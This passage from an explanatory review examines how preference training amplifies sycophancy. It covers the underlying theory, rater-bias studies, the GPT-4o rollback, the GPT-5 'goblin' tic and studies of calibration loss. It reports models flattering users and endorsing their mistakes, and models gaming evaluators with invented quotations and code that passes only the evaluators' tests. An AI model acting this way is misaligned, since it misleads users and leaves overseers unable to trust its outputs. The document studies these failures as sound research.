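χ² squares the ratio, so it is far more sensitive than KL divergence to rare answers that become common. The ten-thousandfold rise described earlier, from one answer in a million to one in a hundred, has a χ² of about 100 despite its small KL divergence. In the medical example, χ² is 4.6 at η = 3, and the bound is a gain of 1.07 standard deviations. At η = 5, χ² is 108 and the bound is a gain of 0.08. At η = 10, χ² is 972 and the bound is a loss of 2.8. With only three possible answers, these bounds happen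 to equal the true changes.

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with an earlier one, ORPO, which subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the learned reward. Across five reinforcement learning environments, policies trained with their method had higher worst-case rewards than ORPO's, and their results varied less as the correlation changed.

The guarantee depends on an accurate value of ρ. In the medical example, ρ is 0.98, and hard training still produces fabrications almost every time. Developers could estimate ρ by having experts carefully score a sample of the base policy's answers. But a sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no fabrications. In that case, the learned and true rewards would agree on every answer in the sample, so the estimate of ρ would be 1 and the penalty would be zero.

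## How does a slight bias in raters become a strong habit in the model?

In the Great Wall example, 62% of raters choose the answer that agrees with the user's mistake over the one that corrects it. An answer is sycophantic if it endorses a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with fact or sound judgement. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model was sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out exactly when training on raters' choices makes sycophancy more common.

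### When training makes a behaviour more common

Let g(x, y) measure some behaviour in answer y to prompt x. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues prove that for the ideal policy π at optimisation pressure η,

average of g under π − average of g under π₀ = Cov₀( g, exp(η·r) ) / Z(x)

Cov₀ is the covariance over the base policy's answers, and Z(x) is the average of exp(η·r) over the same answers. Z(x) is always positive, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight exp(η·r) among the base policy's answers. The proof starts from the exponential formula, which gives the average of g under π as the base policy's average of g·exp(η·r), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z(x).

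The theorem takes a simpler form when answers are classed only as agreeing or not agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of exp(η·r) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over all its other answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

At η = 4 in the Great Wall example, the agreeing answer has a reward of 1.5, so m₁ is e⁶, or about 403. Six in seven of the other answers are corrections with a reward of 1.0, and the rest are evasions with a reward of 0, so m₀ is about 47. Multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, about 8.6, raises them from 0.43 to 3.7, so the probability of agreement rises from 0.30 to 0.79. At η = 1, the probability rose only to 0.44.

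With just two possible answers and a reward model that reproduces the raters' choices exactly, the formula becomes

trained odds = base odds × (raters' odds)^η

Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that doesn't 56% of the time, and the base policy gives the two answers equally often. At η = 1, the trained policy also agrees 56% of the time. At η = 10, it agrees about 92% of the time. Training raises the raters' odds to the power η, so a small preference can become a near-certainty without any further error.

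A similar theorem holds for best-of-N sampling. The change equals N·Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. Because U depends only on how the answers rank, a 51% preference for agreement has the same effect as a 99% preference, provided the reward model learns the preference correctly. In the Great Wall example, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 76% of the time.

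Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the base policy is already confident of the right answer. This protection weakens as η increases. If the base policy agreed with the user in only 0.1% of answers, training would raise that to 0.9% at η = 4 and to 96% at η = 20.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

When η is small, exp(η·r) is close to 1 + η·r, and whether the model agrees more or less often depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of the base policy's agreeing answers minus that of its other answers. In the example, the gap is 1.5 − 0.86, or 0.64. The predicted rise in the probability of agreeing is the gap times η times the base probabilities of agreeing and not agreeing, 0.3 and 0.7. At η = 1, the predicted rise is 0.135 and the true rise is 0.137.

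The gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias as the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, with both answers drawn from the base policy. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, each log-odds is the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the mixed-pair bias equals the mean reward gap. In the example, the log-odds are 0.5 when the other answer is a correction and 1.5 when it is an evasion, and their weighted average is again 0.64.

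A majority of raters can favour agreement even when this average is negative, because answers that almost always lose have large negative log-odds. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then pick the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed comparisons, but the mixed-pair bias is −0.09, and very mild training makes agreement rarer.

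That example is not very reassuring in practice, because the effect has already reversed by η = 0.1. Training mostly removes the absurd answers and promotes the plausible ones that agree. At realistic pressures, the highest rewards in each group matter most, and they can make agreement more or less common. Suppose instead that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% are excellent and have a reward of 5. Raters pick agreement in 72% of mixed comparisons, and the mean reward gap favours agreement by 0.95. Training at η = 1 makes agreement more common than under the base policy, but training at η = 2 makes it less common. Conversely, a few very persuasive sycophantic answers could increase sycophancy even if corrections scored higher on average.

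Mixed-pair bias and the reward gap also stop being equal when raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive bias still produces a positive gap if the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If all true and predicted choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points can lower the gap by at most 0.22. They also construct a case with four answers in which the bias is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

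### A penalty on agreement

The theorem leads directly to a correction. Subtracting

λ = max( 0, (1/η) · log(m₁/m₀) )

from the reward of every agreeing answer cancels the factor m₁/m₀, so agreement stays as common as it was under the base policy. At η = 4 in the example, λ is about 0.54. The reward for agreeing falls from 1.5 to 0.96, and the probability of agreement returns from 0.79 to 0.30. The model corrects the user 70% of the time, up from 60% under the base policy, and almost never evades. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the normally trained policy.

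The right penalty would be 0.59 at η = 1 and would approach 0.50 as η increased. It only keeps the model from endorsing the false belief more often, so the model still endorses it in 30% of its answers.

To apply the penalty, developers must know which prompts contain a false belief, and they need a reliable way to detect agreement. Users often only imply their views, and a selective or softly worded answer can implicitly endorse them. A policy trained against a detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief, because calculating one for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. They did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

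Removing one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) considers reward models that rely on several correlated features, each carrying some information about quality, and warns that penalising one feature redirects optimisation to the others. For example, an answer could praise the user's school talk and never mention the Great Wall. A detector might not count the praise as agreement, but raters might like it for much the same reason. The paper cites a study of length bias in which two corrections made reward depend less on length but also made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the corrections more than doubled the reward model's failure rate.

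### How often reward models favour agreement

To test how common the reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the test set in Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it. Three public reward models scored the answers. They had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

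On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, which Shapira and colleagues call a positive reward tilt. On most prompts, the correcting answers scored higher. Positive tilt was slightly more common with challenges to a previous answer than with suggestions, and its rate was similar for all three reward models.

Some of the measured tilt may also reflect style, since the two instructions may have produced responses that differed in tone or length. The researchers did not control for either, and reward models often give higher scores to confident or encouraging prose. At least one prompt also had no factual answer, because the user was guessing the model's favourite colour.

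A second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts if sycophancy will rise or fall. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N grew, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative one. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, but the tilt measured on one model's answers still predicted the change in another's. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

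### What raters like

Raters may favour answers that agree with a user's mistake because they notice the mistake but prefer a supportive answer, or because they don't notice it. The comparison data looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If a user says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, for example, teaching raters that it isn't would help only if they believed the claim.

Sharma and colleagues examined which features of an answer predicted raters' choices in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described the two answers in each pair by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features predicted raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the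 most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, which is roughly the 56–44 split in the calculation above. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

This analysis did not account for whether the user's beliefs were right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. An AI grader first judged whether each user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of the examples checked.

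They applied the grader to three datasets. In each, raters picked the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. In all three, the most common outcome was that both answers were equally agreeable.

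Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user stated a correct fact. The datasets differed most on invalid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters therefore don't seem to prefer flattery in general. But a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement, even with invalid claims.

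Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to pick the answer that agrees with it. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but its overall figure does not, because it is lower than the figure for Anthropic's data, whose raters were crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in topics, instructions and raters, so this comparison can't settle the question.

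### What raters fail to notice

In another of Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the raters had no stake in the belief because they had not voiced it themselves. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write persuasive answers that endorsed them, using a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, compared each of these answers with one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

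The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Much of that may have been because it favoured detail, and the bare corrections offered no explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the selected answers to the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have cut this to about 25%, so better answers were often available.

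Raters' blind spots affected RLHF well before it was used to train chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object while people compared video clips of its attempts. The robot instead held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The error came from the evaluators' limited view rather than their tastes, and the researchers dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

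*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard training produces similar results with language. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model was given a story of about 5,000 tokens and had to choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice. The researchers trained the model with PPO against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

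The researchers then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after in each setting, without saying which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements, so they had a reason to look for errors instead of choosing what they liked.

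| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Before training, the story model often made up irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself. Afterwards, its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. After training, the programming model's code was harder to read and avoided the errors that evaluators usually looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests but typically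 failed the first test an evaluator tried.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, an average of 558 seconds against 540, so they did not seem to be trying less hard. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was a realistic test. They inspected the code and found that the reward models scored arguments without seeing the story. The model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they repeated the training with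 the Chatbot Arena reward, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in Wen and colleagues' experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model but again withheld most of the story, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only reason for the original result.

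Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their trained model was still wrong 28% of the time, so whether people would catch those errors remains untested. They did not rerun the programming task, but they found that about a third of its prompts were cut short and that answers were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had also not seen the full text of the story.

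Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF increases deception, but they show what can happen when a model is rewarded for sounding plausible and the reward contains little or no information about truth. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts the same problem when raters see only part of what happened. Such conditions could also arise without a coding error, for example when a model summarises a file that its rater has no time to read.

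### How much training adds

If training greatly amplified raters' biases, models should become noticeably more sycophantic during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. The three tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and flattering users who asked for personal advice.

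Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a percentage point. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning started. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise writing that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers applied best-of-N sampling with the same reward model to another model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

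These results are compatible with the covariance theorem, under which training can reduce a behaviour as well as increase it. They contradict the common assumption that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, at least for these open models. But they don't directly test the effect of human raters, because two of the three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, learned from AI-generated answer pairs that no person had ranked.

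The timing may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested whether models would give up correct answers when faced with a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which included citations. The pretrained models did so 59 to 78% of the time, more often than after fine-tuning. By contrast, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a companion study in which models rarely gave in to a bare challenge before post-training but gave in more often afterwards.

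Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by changing only the reward. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. An AI judge supplied the scores, using written criteria that either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained to favour their opposites. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they were likely to reward sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

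Training can also amplify a bias that nobody expressed. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer 12% of the time when a user objected, and 32% of the time after DPO. For about half of the training pairs, the developers had taken the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, without asking anyone to compare them. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving up a correct answer.

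The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, so the student learned the differences between the two models, including this one. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Removing suspicious examples did not fix the problem, because the signal was spread thinly across the data. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the large-and-small-model pairs reduced the student's rate to 0.6%.

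## What has gone wrong in deployed models?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the reward and could repeat the training with one thing changed, whereas a company updating a product changes many things at once and publishes little about them. OpenAI has twice traced a fault in ChatGPT to a particular reward signal. Outside researchers have also measured flattery and overconfidence in finished models, but it is harder to link these faults to training.

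### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two weeks before this update, OpenAI had published a version of its rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), with a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under these rules, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and a model asked to critique someone's work should give constructive criticism as well as praise. The rules also forbid white lies, so if a user admits to cheating on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them, the model should not promise that she will.

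The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. A week later, OpenAI wrote that the new model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a milder example in which a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

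The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal received.

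The company often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. Separate tests can miss a problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reward for correcting a user's mistake exceeds the reward for agreeing by 0.6, and the base policy corrects twice as often as it agrees. At η = 10, the trained model agrees about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose three changes each narrow the gap by 0.25. Any one of them raises agreement only to 1.5%, but all three together make the reward for agreeing higher by 0.15 and raise agreement to 69%.

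### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that the company had A/B tested a handful of candidate versions. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

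An A/B test of this kind could hardly have revealed the fault. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same kind of approval that it had just added to training. Choosing the most popular of several candidate models also works like best-of-N sampling, so this step could have picked the most flattering version even if the new reward had contributed little.

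Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

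### The rollback and the evidence for the cause

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in late March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If the March version was already sycophantic, the April changes can explain only the increase since then.

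OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

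The causal evidence is fairly weak. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the changes "may have played a part". It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no results from a version trained without the thumbs signal. The rollback removed every change at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

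According to the Times investigation, the teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but it isn't a second test because it comes from other people's accounts of the same internal inquiry. The explanation is plausible because small biases in a reward can become strong tendencies in a model's behaviour, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons.

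Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, described a similar case, according to The Decoder's news report *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. He said that developers had deliberately used RLHF to make a model sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. This is one person's account, and the report gives no data to support it.

### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

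After the rollback, OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities. Training for one of these, "Nerdy", led its models to start mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, as the company explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI had wanted this personality to use language playfully, and only for users who selected it.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which the company did not find especially alarming.

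A larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4 prompted a second analysis. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Those figures imply that Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

The prompt for the Nerdy personality asks for playful language, which could have caused some of this directly, so OpenAI looked at the training itself. It used Codex, its coding agent, to find outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compare them with other outputs for the same task. The personality's reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

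Each comparison was between outputs for the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain the result. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness, not the words themselves, may have raised their reward. Training would still have made the words more common, because the covariance theorem requires only that they correlate with high reward. OpenAI did not report how large the differences in reward were.

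OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Fine-tuning data probably spread them further. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a tic that earned a high reward can end up in text that a later model learns to imitate. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

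OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when the creature is clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

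This evidence is stronger than that for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified a reward that favoured the behaviour and tracked its spread during training. The fall in mentions of goblins when the company withdrew the personality adds less, since it may only show that the prompt encouraged them. A direct test would train two models that differed only in this reward, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also reports no results for a model trained entirely after the fix.

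Human comparisons may not have been used in the goblin case. OpenAI says it designed the reward to encourage the personality, but doesn't say whether the scores came from people, written criteria or an AI judge. The case therefore shows what can happen when training optimises an imperfect reward, as RLHF also does, but it is not evidence about raters.

### Advice that people trust

OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of how flattery affects users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done and how people react. They tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature.

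*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, gives as its main figure that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The gaps behind this figure are in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative difference. On the requests for advice, human responses endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, and it means the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did.

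The other two sets of prompts do not allow a relative comparison with humans. On the Reddit posts, models sided with the poster 51% of the time, and the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts that people condemned. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, but there was no human rate for these. The overall figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. The Decoder reports that rates on the Reddit posts ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen.

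These rates count only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. On the requests for advice, 57 to 86% of responses did neither, depending on the model. When Cheng and colleagues included those responses in the total, all the models except Qwen and Mistral-7B still endorsed users more often than humans did.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a response that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

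| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare average ratings after a sycophantic response with those after a critical one. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic response, compared with 75% after a critical one. Neither a warmer style nor the label significantly changed participants' judgement of the dispute. People trusted a response less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

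Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the live chat, its quality rating was about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. A thumbs-up given at that moment would have rewarded the response that left people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether participants would still prefer that response weeks later, after seeing how the dispute turned out.

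In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though they had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. The experiment therefore measures the difference between the effects of endorsement and condemnation. Some of that difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence, and criticism was not always the right response. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and add that people often took neutral responses as approval.

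The study also does not isolate RLHF as a cause. It compared finished models with people rather than comparing models before and after preference training. In the live chat, the researchers used a system prompt to make the chatbot sycophantic. They suggest, as a possible mechanism, that training on users' immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. The GPT-4o results come from a version released in November 2024, so they do not measure the effect of the April 2025 update.

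### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Excess confidence is harder for a user to recognise than flattery. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early and well-known case of a model losing calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities the pretrained GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was much worse.

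Although GPT-4 became less well calibrated, it did equally well on average before and after RLHF across the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested, and it became much better at rejecting common misconceptions. OpenAI attributes the loss of calibration to post-training as a whole, so its report does not show how much of the loss came from RLHF.

RLHF could cause such a loss without changing which options the model picks. Suppose a model gives the first of two options a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time in such cases. If raters also prefer the first option 60% of the time, training at η = 10 raises its probability to about 99%. The model still picks the same option and is right 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a similar explanation called "preference collapse", in which training on preferences concentrates probability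 on one answer and neglects others that may be correct.

Developers do not want models to be overconfident. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, worse than a hedged wrong answer or no answer. But those rules concern what a model tells the user, while the GPT-4 result concerns the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, and the two can differ. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites 2023 research that found instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities, and later work that found stated confidence was often too high.

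Common benchmarks may make matters worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model then scores best by always guessing, and developers who select models by accuracy may never notice that calibration has declined.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the change in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model about 22,000 factual questions before and after post-training, and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer as the model's confidence. They counted an error as confident if the model's confidence was at least 95%. In a well-calibrated model, no more than about 5% of all answers given with that much confidence should be wrong.

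| Model | Confident errors before post-training | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

After post-training, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. The models also answered fewer questions correctly, but this explains little of the increase. Mistral-7B, for example, made 22% more errors in total but 14 times as many confident ones. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

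Part of the increase in confident errors after post-training comes from the format of the conversation. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. When Huang and colleagues removed the template and used the same plain prompts as for the pretrained models, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their pretrained versions. Without the template, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. These figures appear to contradict the researchers' conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase.

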